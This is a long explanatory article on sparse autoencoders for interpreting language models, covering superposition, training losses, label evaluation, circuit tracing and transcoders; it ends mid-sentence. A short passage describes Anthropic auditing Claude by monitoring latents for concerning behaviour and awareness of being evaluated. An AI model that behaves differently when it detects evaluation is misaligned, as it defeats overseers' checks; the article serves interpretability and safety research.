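# Sparse Autoencoders and the Trade of Efficiency for Readable Features in Language Models

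## What a sparse autoencoder does to a language model's activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers that a language model computes partway through processing a word and rewrites it as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each of the few nonzero entries stands for one thing a person could name, such as the text being in French or the last character being an apostrophe. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do in terms of their internal parts. It rests on the superposition hypothesis, a guess about how language models store information, and the case for accepting the technique's drawbacks depends a good deal on how far that guess is right.

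### Inside a language model

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's list and adds the result back in, so the list is a running sum of what the layers have contributed. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

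Neurons are the units inside the MLP part. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight fixed during training, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function. The simplest such function, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. The word "activations" also means the whole list of numbers at one place in the network for one token, and most of what follows uses this second sense. In Pythia-70M, a small open model with about 70 million learned weights, the residual stream holds 512 numbers per token. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions, which is why researchers often talk about directions and angles.

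Researchers can study what a network has learned by collecting the inputs that most activate each neuron and looking for what those inputs share. This sometimes works very well in image-recognition networks, where researchers have found neurons that respond to curves or to the snouts of dogs. It often fails in language models. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit that responds to one thing monosemantic. The residual stream is even harder to interpret this way, because there is no reason to expect its individual entries to mean anything. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and the model would behave identically with entirely different entries.

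### The superposition hypothesis

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard, gives the most influential explanation of why training would produce neurons like that. It starts from the idea that a model represents features (properties of the input or of the coming output) as directions in the space of activations. The model records that a feature is present by adding a step in that feature's direction, and a longer step means a stronger presence. The classic evidence comes from arithmetic on the lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen".

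If features are directions, a model can store more of them than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of 512 dimensions holds only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. The superposition hypothesis is that models store features this way, and that a neuron looks polysemantic because many features contribute to its activation. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, a measurement along a neighbouring direction picks up a little of it too.

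Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would store more features than it has dimensions. They generated random lists of feature values and trained a small network to compress each list into fewer numbers, then recover the original with a ReLU at the end. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often the features were present. When all five were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

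A case with three features in two dimensions is small enough to work by hand. When the three are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

- first feature: (1, 0)
- second feature: (−0.5, 0.87)
- third feature: (−0.5, −0.87)

The stored point for a set of features is the sum of the directions of those that are active. A feature is read back by multiplying the stored point by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adding the products, and changing a negative sum to zero.

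| Active features, each with value 1 | Stored point | Readings for the three features | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is all negative, so the ReLU removes it and the reading is exact. When two are active, each cancels part of the other, and each reading is half the right value. The stored point is then the exact negative of the third direction, so the network cannot distinguish "first and second" from "a negative amount of the third". When all three are active, the directions cancel completely. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this produces the same point as no active features, so no method of reading can separate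 the two cases.

So the scheme works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Suppose each of the three features is active on one token in a hundred, independently of the others. Then only about one in a hundred of the tokens with any active feature has more than one, and the readings are nearly always right. If each feature is active half the time, four in seven of those tokens have more than one. Shi and colleagues analyze an even smaller case, in which two features share a single number, one stored as plus and the other as minus. If each feature is active with probability *p*, sharing gives an expected squared error of 2*p*², against *p* for keeping one feature and discarding the other. Sharing gives the smaller error whenever *p* is below one half, and at one in a hundred its error is fifty times smaller. Language seems to be full of features much rarer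 than that. For example, a model may have a feature for a minor public figure whose name appears less than once in a million tokens.

These results show that superposition happens in tiny networks whose features the experimenters chose. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to real models, where nobody has a list of the true features to check against. The superposition hypothesis predicts polysemantic neurons, but they are weak evidence for it because they can also arise when features don't overlap. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which two neurons store two features at right angles, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but there are still only two features in two dimensions, and they don't interfere with each other. The hypothesis was meant to explain why neurons in language models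 are hard to read, and some researchers now dispute that they are as unreadable as was thought. Superposition is still the working assumption behind sparse autoencoders.

### From stored features to a dictionary

If models do store features this way, researchers have broadly two options, which they can also combine. They can build models without superposition, or leave the model alone and work out afterwards which directions it uses. Elhage and colleagues noted that the second approach cannot damage the model's performance, but that nobody knows how many features to look for and the job is enormous. For a large model, researchers would start with a table of something like millions of neurons by billions of tokens, then break it down into a set of directions perhaps a thousand times more numerous than the neurons.

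The triangle shows why the features can be recovered. The point (0.5, 0.87) could have come from the first and second features at value 1, from those two at value 2 with the third at value 1, or from infinitely many other combinations. If the features are sparse and their values cannot be negative, the right combination is the one with the smallest total. Someone who knows the three directions can therefore recover pairs that the simple reading gets wrong by half. It is harder to find the directions too, given only a large collection of stored points.

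That task is older than language models. In the 1990s the vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of elements that could build any patch of a natural photograph using only a few at a time. The elements they found resembled the edge detectors of the visual cortex, and they proposed that the brain uses a sparse code of this kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the sparse autoencoder as the same mathematical template with a network's activations in place of the images. Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model in 2021. Sharkey and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features and recovered those features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues,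 2023) applied the approach to Pythia models, and a group at Anthropic published similar work on a one-layer model within weeks.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and save the activations from one place, often the residual stream after a particular layer. The autoencoder trains only on these activations, without labels, and the language model does not change.

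The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a list of latents, the units that are meant to capture features. For latent number *i* it computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the activation, a list of *m* numbers, and eᵢ is another list of *m* numbers that gives the direction along which this latent measures x. The dot means the same multiply-and-add as in the triangle. The bias bᵢ is a single number, and when it is negative it acts as a threshold that keeps weak interference from switching the latent on. The result, fᵢ, is the latent's activation, which the ReLU keeps at zero or above. Training sets eᵢ and bᵢ.

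The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the latents:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, dᵢ is the direction that latent *i* adds to it, *c* is a constant offset, and *n* is the number of latents. The latents and their directions together form the dictionary, and *n* is its width. Since a latent at zero adds nothing, the reconstruction on any one token is *c* plus a few directions, each scaled by its latent's activation.

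Training adjusts all these numbers to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over the saved activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first term is the squared error, found by subtracting the reconstruction from the original entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty because it adds up plain sizes rather than squares. The double bars mean the length of a direction, and λ is a number the researcher picks to weigh sparsity against accuracy. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this form on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Including the lengths stops training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and stretching every dᵢ to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues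 instead prevented this by fixing every direction at length one. They also made each latent read and write along the same direction, so that eᵢ equals dᵢ.

The effect of the L1 penalty is easiest to see with one latent. Suppose its direction has length one and an activation contains an amount *a* along it that no other latent accounts for. Setting the latent to *f* adds (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f* to the loss, which is smallest when *f* equals *a* − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ at 0.2, an amount of 1 gives a latent activation of 0.9, and an amount of 0.05 gives zero. A latent therefore stays on only where it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this as a competition among latents. A penalty on squares would leave many small values in place, because the square of a very small value is almost zero. Penalizing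 the number of active latents would be closer to what researchers want, but a count changes in whole steps and gives the usual training methods no slope to use. L1 also shrinks the latents that stay on, which is why the activation in the example is 0.9 when it should be 1. Later designs replace the penalty with other rules, such as keeping a fixed number of the largest latents, partly to avoid this shrinkage.

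The loss has no term for meaning. If the first and second features in the triangle example often occur together, a dictionary with one latent per feature reconstructs the pair with a total activation of 2. A dictionary with an extra latent pointing straight at (0.5, 0.87) reconstructs it just as accurately with a total of 1, so the penalty favours the extra latent even though the model has no such feature. Careful authors therefore use "latent" for what the autoencoder produces and "feature" for what the model represents, because it takes evidence to show that the two match.

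This procedure also differs from the search for the most economical explanation, which makes the triangle solvable. The encoder makes a single pass of multiplying and adding, then applies the ReLU. This is the same crude method that gave halves in the table, except that training can tune its directions and thresholds. It takes far less computation than a search, and some researchers argue that it is also more faithful to the model. The next layer of a language model can itself do little more than multiply, add and apply a simple function, so a feature that only a long search could extract might be one the model cannot use either. Shi and colleagues, who report this argument, note that its proponents did not test it.

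### Why the hidden layer is wide

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input. It might take 100 numbers, force them through a middle layer of 50, and try to restore the original 100, which it can do only by finding regularities that allow compression. A sparse autoencoder instead has a middle layer larger than its input. If the language model has already packed many features into few dimensions, compressing them again would mix them further, and separating them takes at least one latent per feature. Older methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, return at most as many directions as there are dimensions, too few to give each feature its own when features outnumber dimensions.

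*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the sparsity penalty stops the network from learning to copy its input (an identity mapping), which would explain nothing. A wide hidden layer would be useless without this penalty. An ordinary autoencoder restricts the size of the hidden layer, while a sparse autoencoder restricts how many of its units can be active at once.

Researchers choose the dictionary's width without knowing how many features the model has, so the width is not an estimate of that number. Cunningham and colleagues used dictionaries only twice as wide as the residual stream when they compared the readability of their latents with that of other methods' directions. The largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues had 33,554,432 latents, of which fewer than 300, or less than one in 100,000, were active on an average token. This average number of active latents, called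 L0, is the usual measure of sparsity. About 65% of the latents in that dictionary were dead, meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

### The price

The language model stores its features compactly, which is efficient but makes the model hard to read. The dictionary spreads the features out, ideally one per latent, giving up that efficiency for units that people can inspect. This takes computation and labour, and loses some accuracy.

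Templeton and colleagues note that the computation needed to train a dictionary grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so a dictionary that is twice as wide and trained for twice as many steps takes four times as much. Running the dictionary also takes computation. Sparsity doesn't reduce the encoder's work, because the encoder has to compute a reading for every latent to find out which are zero. A dictionary with 33 million latents therefore computes 33 million readings per token and keeps a few hundred. Each dictionary also covers only the place in the network whose activations it was trained on. Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, has more than 400 dictionaries for three sizes of the Gemma 2 language model. According to figures that Shi and colleagues collected, training them took over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3,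 OpenAI's 2020 model.

The description loses accuracy because the reconstruction is never perfect. The reconstruction error is the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Researchers can measure the effect of this error by replacing x with x̂, running the remaining layers, and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Lowering λ improves the reconstruction but makes more latents active. Cunningham and colleagues found that raising it made the reconstruction worse and left fewer latents active. Squared error is an imperfect measure of the harm to the model's predictions because it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and the model may rely heavily on a direction along which they vary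 little.

The latents have no names and come in an arbitrary order, so someone has to work out what each one means. In a dictionary of any substantial size, there are too many to interpret by reading examples by hand. Cunningham and colleagues used an automated procedure that other researchers had devised for neurons. It collects passages on which a latent is active and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. A language model then uses that description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 would be a perfect description and 0 a useless one.

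Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, one described as responding to the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one described as responding to the number 5, with some weaker activity on names, scored 0.57. "Parts of individual names" scored 0.33, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. The fifth, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, which is worse than no description at all. A low score can mean that the latent has no single meaning, or that the language model failed to describe the meaning it has, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

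## The case that more, sparser units are easier to understand

Researchers who defend sparse autoencoders mostly accept these drawbacks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) points out that the space of possible activations in a language model grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so nobody can survey it unless it breaks into parts that make sense individually. Neurons are often poor parts, because an analyst learns very little from seeing that a polysemantic neuron is active. A latent that is active on one token in a thousand, always for the same reason, is much more informative, and the analyst can ignore the thousands of others that are at zero.

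Bricken and colleagues also suspect that a network in superposition is a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser network. If so, a wide dictionary doesn't really add complexity, because it only lists units that the smaller network was already simulating. Before calling a latent understood, they wanted a description of the text that activates it and an effect on the model's output that fits the description.

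### The two studies of 2023

Cunningham and colleagues compared dictionaries of 1,024 latents with four other ways of choosing directions in the residual stream of Pythia-70M: the stream's individual entries, random directions, principal component analysis, and independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are least like a bell curve. They ran the automated labelling procedure on 150 units from each method, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions and GPT-3.5 making the predictions. The latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 they were level with independent component analysis, and in the final layer they barely improved on the alternatives.

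Sparse autoencoders may work less well late in a model. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that late latents may be easiest to describe by what they make the model predict next, which GPT-4 was not shown. Their results were mixed for the MLP layers, which do have neurons to compare against. Many latents scored better than the neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score.

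Bricken and colleagues got a cleaner result from a simpler model, which had one layer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations of those neurons, concentrating on a dictionary with 4,096. They trusted human judgement above any automatic score, so Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, graded latents and neurons blind. Many neurons seem to have one meaning until someone checks their weaker activations, so the team divided each unit's range of activation into equal bands, and Jermyn graded 412 bands from 162 units. They considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median band scored 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not even guess what the neuron represented. Jermyn was the only annotator, and the team had left out 460 latents that were dead or almost never active, but it is hard to attribute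 such a large gap to those choices.

Claude then repeated the exercise on more units and also predicted activations better for latents than for neurons. In a further test, Claude used only a unit's description to judge which tokens the unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Templeton and colleagues later found that latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were also easier to describe than neurons.

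### From a label to an intervention

Predicting when a latent is active tests only part of the claim, because the latent could track something in the text that the model never uses. To test its effect, researchers change the latent's activation from fᵢ to a new value gᵢ and add the difference to the model's own activation:

x′ = x + (gᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ

The rest of the model then runs on x′. Setting gᵢ to zero removes the latent's contribution, and a high gᵢ forces it on. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain that the edit should start from x and not from the reconstruction x̂, because replacing x with an edited reconstruction also discards the reconstruction error. Any change in the output would then mix the effect of the edit with damage from the autoencoder.

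Bricken and colleagues ran the whole sequence of tests on one latent labelled "Arabic script", a label that is easy to check because the script has its own character codes. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but it accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When they set the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they gave the model the numbers 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model continued with text that fit the label instead of more numbers. The latent's pattern would have been hard to find by looking at neurons, because only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those 20 was Arabic.

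The intervention is separate evidence because the autoencoder is trained only on activations. Its loss does not depend on what the model does next, so training cannot have made the effect match the label. Cunningham and colleagues found the same kind of match for a latent that is active on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to a following "s", as in "let's".

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked latents they could check by looking at characters. They also had a latent for text about fantasy games, but nobody can write a simple rule to identify such text. For most latents, researchers have to rely on a language model to write and test the label.

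### How labels mislead

Researchers usually label a unit by showing a language model the passages on which the unit is most active. The resulting label can be too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every use of "stop" got a high score. That label has good recall because it covers all the tokens on which the unit is active, but poor precision because the unit is inactive on most of the tokens the label covers.

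Small tests rarely catch this mistake. Cunningham and colleagues scored each label on 640 tokens, split into five 64-token fragments on which the latent was highly active and five random ones. If "stop" appeared once in 10,000 tokens outside those two phrases, the sample would have only about a 6% chance of including a case that exposed the mistake.

Inaccurate descriptions are a bigger problem in wider dictionaries because the latents are narrower. *FADE* (2025), which introduces four measures of how well a description fits a latent, reports worse fits in wider dictionaries. A slightly inaccurate description may still match a latent in a small dictionary but miss its narrower counterpart in a large one. The fault is in the descriptions, and the latents may still be coherent.

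Labels can also be too narrow. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects to the label "the Golden Gate Bridge" for the best-known latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. It estimates by eye, from a published graph, that under 10% of the latent's activations fit the label. Templeton and colleagues had already reported that weaker activations include other bridges and monuments. They argue that the strongest activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the model's behaviour. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to steer a model, but it is less helpful to someone reading a transcript in which the latent is only weakly active.

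Showing the language model a wider range of examples doesn't solve this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tested labels on 100 active examples, ten from each tenth of the latent's activation range, and 100 inactive ones. Labels based on top examples were specific but missed much of the range, while labels based on the whole range were too broad. Testing only on the strongest activations would have hidden the gaps in the labels based on top examples.

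More recent work uses stricter tests. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a language model reads 15 passages that activate a latent and writes ten similar ones, and the latent's score is the share of new passages that also activate it. Some latents that looked interpretable from their top examples scored low. In preliminary trials, also giving the model the latent's label made the new passages less likely to activate it.

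*SAEExplainer* (2026) checks labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, in much the same way. Neuronpedia labelled one latent as web development instructions, but passages written to match that label did not activate it, while material about the programming language Dart did. Another latent, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These two cases were chosen to showcase a system for writing better labels, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

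Tests can also include hard negatives, passages that an overly broad label would wrongly cover. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes them from text where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. One language model writes the labels and another tests them, then they swap roles. In *SAGE* (2025), an AI agent writes the label by proposing several explanations for a latent, testing them on the autoencoder and revising them. This process also allows for latents that respond to more than one thing.

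In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's label. Evidence is weak if it consists only of selected active examples, and moderate if the label predicts activation on unseen active and inactive examples. Stronger evidence requires testing the label against hard negatives and counterexamples. By this standard, the automatic scores of 2023 were moderate evidence at best, and they also report that untrained models get similar scores in some settings.

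One response is to discard latents that lack a good label. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a tool that distinguishes AI-written from human-written text. They had a language model label each latent based on ten documents, then tested the label on 50 others by having the model predict how strongly each document activated the latent. They kept only latents whose predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.7 or higher, and trained a simple classifier on those.

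Filtering lowered accuracy only slightly when the dictionaries were first tuned on text from the task. On a test set unlike the training data, the filtered classifier ranked a random AI text above a random human one 95.3% of the time, compared with 95.9% with all the latents and 85.6% for an ordinary neural detector. Without the tuning, filtering lowered the figure from 94.2% to 88.2%. The neural detector did better on text like its training data, at 99.8% compared with 96.9% for the tuned and filtered classifier. But with the filtered classifier, someone accused of submitting AI writing could at least see which named properties of the text counted against them.

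### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

The usual alternative to a dictionary is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one chosen property. Each probe needs its own labelled examples. Templeton and colleagues argue that a dictionary, once trained, provides millions of candidate concepts, and that one or a few well-chosen prompts are usually enough to find a relevant latent. In a few case studies, they also built probes from the same handful of examples. Most of these probes failed to steer the model as intended, though the researchers don't claim that this would hold with more data. Each dictionary covers only one place in one model, and its latents still have to be labelled after training. But the training itself can be quick, and Cunningham and colleagues could train one of their dictionaries in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

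The other advantage, according to Templeton and colleagues, is that a dictionary can reveal concepts nobody had predicted. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do, and the model replied that it had. One of the latents active just before this answer represented internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they set it to twice its maximum value, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget. They had not expected this latent to matter, so they would have had no reason to train a probe for it.

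They also point to a dispute over a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. The model used directions to represent whether each piece belonged to the player about to move. Researchers had assumed it would represent whether each piece was black or white, so they concluded that it did not store the board as directions. Learning a dictionary would not have depended on that assumption.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw general advice from this about when to use dictionaries. They grant that simpler methods have done better when the researcher can name the concept in advance, as in detecting whether a text mentions dogs or making a model less sycophantic. They think dictionaries are especially useful when the researcher is trying to find out which concepts matter, for example in what makes people click on a headline. These concepts can be familiar ones. Everyone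 understands surprise, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks.

Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of texts, picked out the latents that best predicted an outcome, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks". According to Peng and colleagues, this produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. Other researchers have applied the approach to language models. One group found that the larger of two OLMo 2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Another found a preference for toxic replies in the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots.

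The argument is persuasive largely because unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. Once a label suggests that surprise matters, a researcher can mark the headlines for surprise directly and test the idea without the latent. The test would be sound even if the latent had missed half of the surprising headlines, whereas the same fault would damage the result in detection or steering. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still think the most important problems involve concepts already known. A follow-up test also can't recover a concept that is missing from the dictionary.

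### Auditing Claude

Anthropic uses dictionaries in a similar way to study its own models. In the usual procedure, described in its *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers find transcripts in which Claude behaves in a concerning way and look for important latents active in them. These latents often indicate something more general about the model, such as distress or awareness that it is being evaluated. Researchers can then monitor other transcripts for the same latents. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanied the model, researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents.

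The difficulty is that an autoencoder produces a separate list of active latents for every token, so even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of activations. Many of them concern syntax or the particular words used, which matter little to someone checking for unsafe behaviour.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, offer a simple remedy. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant:

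x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T

Here T is the number of tokens in the turn. The average has as many entries as a single activation, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder could train on it without any change to its design. Averaging keeps much of the information about topic and tone, which tend to persist through a reply, and smooths away much of the information about grammar and spelling, which vary from one token to the next.

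The per-token and turn-averaged autoencoders were both trained on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, using a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each had 32,768 latents, with an average of 128 active at once. On a reply of 351 tokens, the per-token autoencoder would produce about 45,000 activations and the turn-averaged one about 128.

In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, and the assistant answered 95 (the correct answer is 88). The strongest per-token latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while a turn-averaged latent was labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Der and colleagues chose this example because the contrast was clear, but they also ran a systematic comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

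The first part of the comparison measured discrimination, meaning how well the judge could use a set of latents to pick the right turn from ten. The judge succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with per-token latents, which often correspond to specific words or phrases in the turn. The second part measured coverage. The judge saw both sets and chose the turn-averaged latents as the more complete description of the turn 77% of the time. Coverage is probably more useful to an auditor, who already knows which transcript they are reading. It is also harder to measure, because there is no right answer to check a language model's preference against. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

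Averaging loses the detail of individual tokens. Der and colleagues measured squared error on a scale where 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than returning all zeros. The turn-averaged autoencoder had an error of 0.097 on averages but 1.799 on single tokens. They therefore also trained a nested version, in which half of the latents reconstruct the average and the full set reconstructs each token. Its error was 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on single tokens, close to the per-token autoencoder's 0.162. The nested version also had a latent for incorrect answers to puzzles.

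## The case that circuits are easier to trace through these units

An auditor who finds a latent for distress active in a transcript still doesn't know what activated it or whether it affected the reply. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, a set of units and connections that together produce a behaviour. They can trace circuits through the model's own neurons, but polysemantic neurons make the result hard to interpret. If each neuron responds to four unrelated kinds of text, a connection between two neurons could have sixteen different meanings, and a chain of four neurons could have 256. Using larger components, such as whole layers, leaves fewer parts to trace, but each part has even more unrelated functions.

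Nearly all the latents in a dictionary are zero on any one prompt, so an analyst can start with the few that are active and ask which affected the output. If their labels are right, a connection between two of them also has only one meaning.

### Circuits built from latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed a step-by-step method for tracing circuits through autoencoder features. They trained autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M, with dictionaries 64 times as wide as the activations. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. The model should assign a higher probability to "is" after "The teacher" and to "are" after "The teachers". The quantity they wanted to explain, *m*, is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".

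The direct way to measure a latent's effect is to run the model on "The teacher", give that one latent the value it has on "The teachers", and see how far *m* moves. With tens of thousands of latents in every dictionary, this would take far too many runs. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate all the effects together:

estimated effect = (value on "The teachers" − value on "The teacher") × gradient

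The gradient is the rate at which *m* changes when the latent's activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the model, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for every latent. Suppose a latent for plural nouns is at 0 on "The teacher" and at 2 on "The teachers", and its gradient is 0.3. Its estimated effect is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 in favour of "are". This method assumes that *m* changes at a constant rate between the two values. Its estimates were too low in the earliest layers, so the team used a slower version that takes gradients at ten points between the values.

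They then keep the latents whose estimated effect, in either direction, exceeds a threshold, and filter the connections between latents in a similar way. They also keep the reconstruction error, which made up 1–15% of the variation in the activations, as a separate error node in the circuit, because dropping it would delete part of the model. This node lets them see how much of the behaviour passes through something they cannot read.

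To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it, which here means fixing each node at its average value over the data. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that survives:

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* in the full model − *m* with everything ablated)

Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because some of the 100 nodes are error nodes, each of which holds 512 numbers rather than one. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model. Ablating nodes from the circuit while leaving every error node in place gives a cleaner comparison. Removing only a few nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task, while achieving the same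 effect with neurons required removing hundreds.

A circuit small enough to read by hand explains less of the model's behaviour. The team labelled an 86-node circuit for completing sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". In one pathway, latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In another, latents that detect the boundary of the relative clause help carry that information to the end of the clause. The algorithm is sensible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

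The team also used a circuit to repair a classifier, which they had trained on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do well by detecting gender. The researchers found a circuit of 67 latents behind its answers, inspected them, and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including some that promote female-associated language. They set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

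| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Agreement with gender (%) | Accuracy on profession in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

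With retraining, the repaired classifier did about as well as one trained without the biased data. The team gave up on choosing neurons by hand because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they picked the neurons using balanced data, which the latent-based method did not use, the result was much worse. However, they had planted the gender cue themselves, so they knew what to look for. Someone auditing a real classifier would have to recognize an irrelevant latent without knowing the cue in advance.

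### Transcoders

A circuit of this kind describes how latents affect one another on particular inputs. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain that this is unsatisfying because the effects may differ on other inputs. For example, an experiment on one sentence might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent, but not whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether the Polish surname has no effect in some other sentences. This uncertainty comes from the MLP layer between the two latents. An ordinary latent is a mixture of very many neurons, and each neuron's response to a change depends on the rest of its input.

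Their remedy is the transcoder, a wide, sparse substitute for the MLP layer. It has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but researchers train it to predict the layer's output from its input:

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here MLP(x) is what the real layer adds to the residual stream, TC(x) is what the transcoder would add, and the second term is the usual sparsity penalty. Each latent reads along one direction before the layer and writes along another after it, so tracing a circuit no longer requires going through the layer's neurons.

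This makes the connections easy to calculate. The residual stream is a running sum, and a later latent begins by measuring that sum along its own input direction. The contribution of each earlier latent is therefore a separate term:

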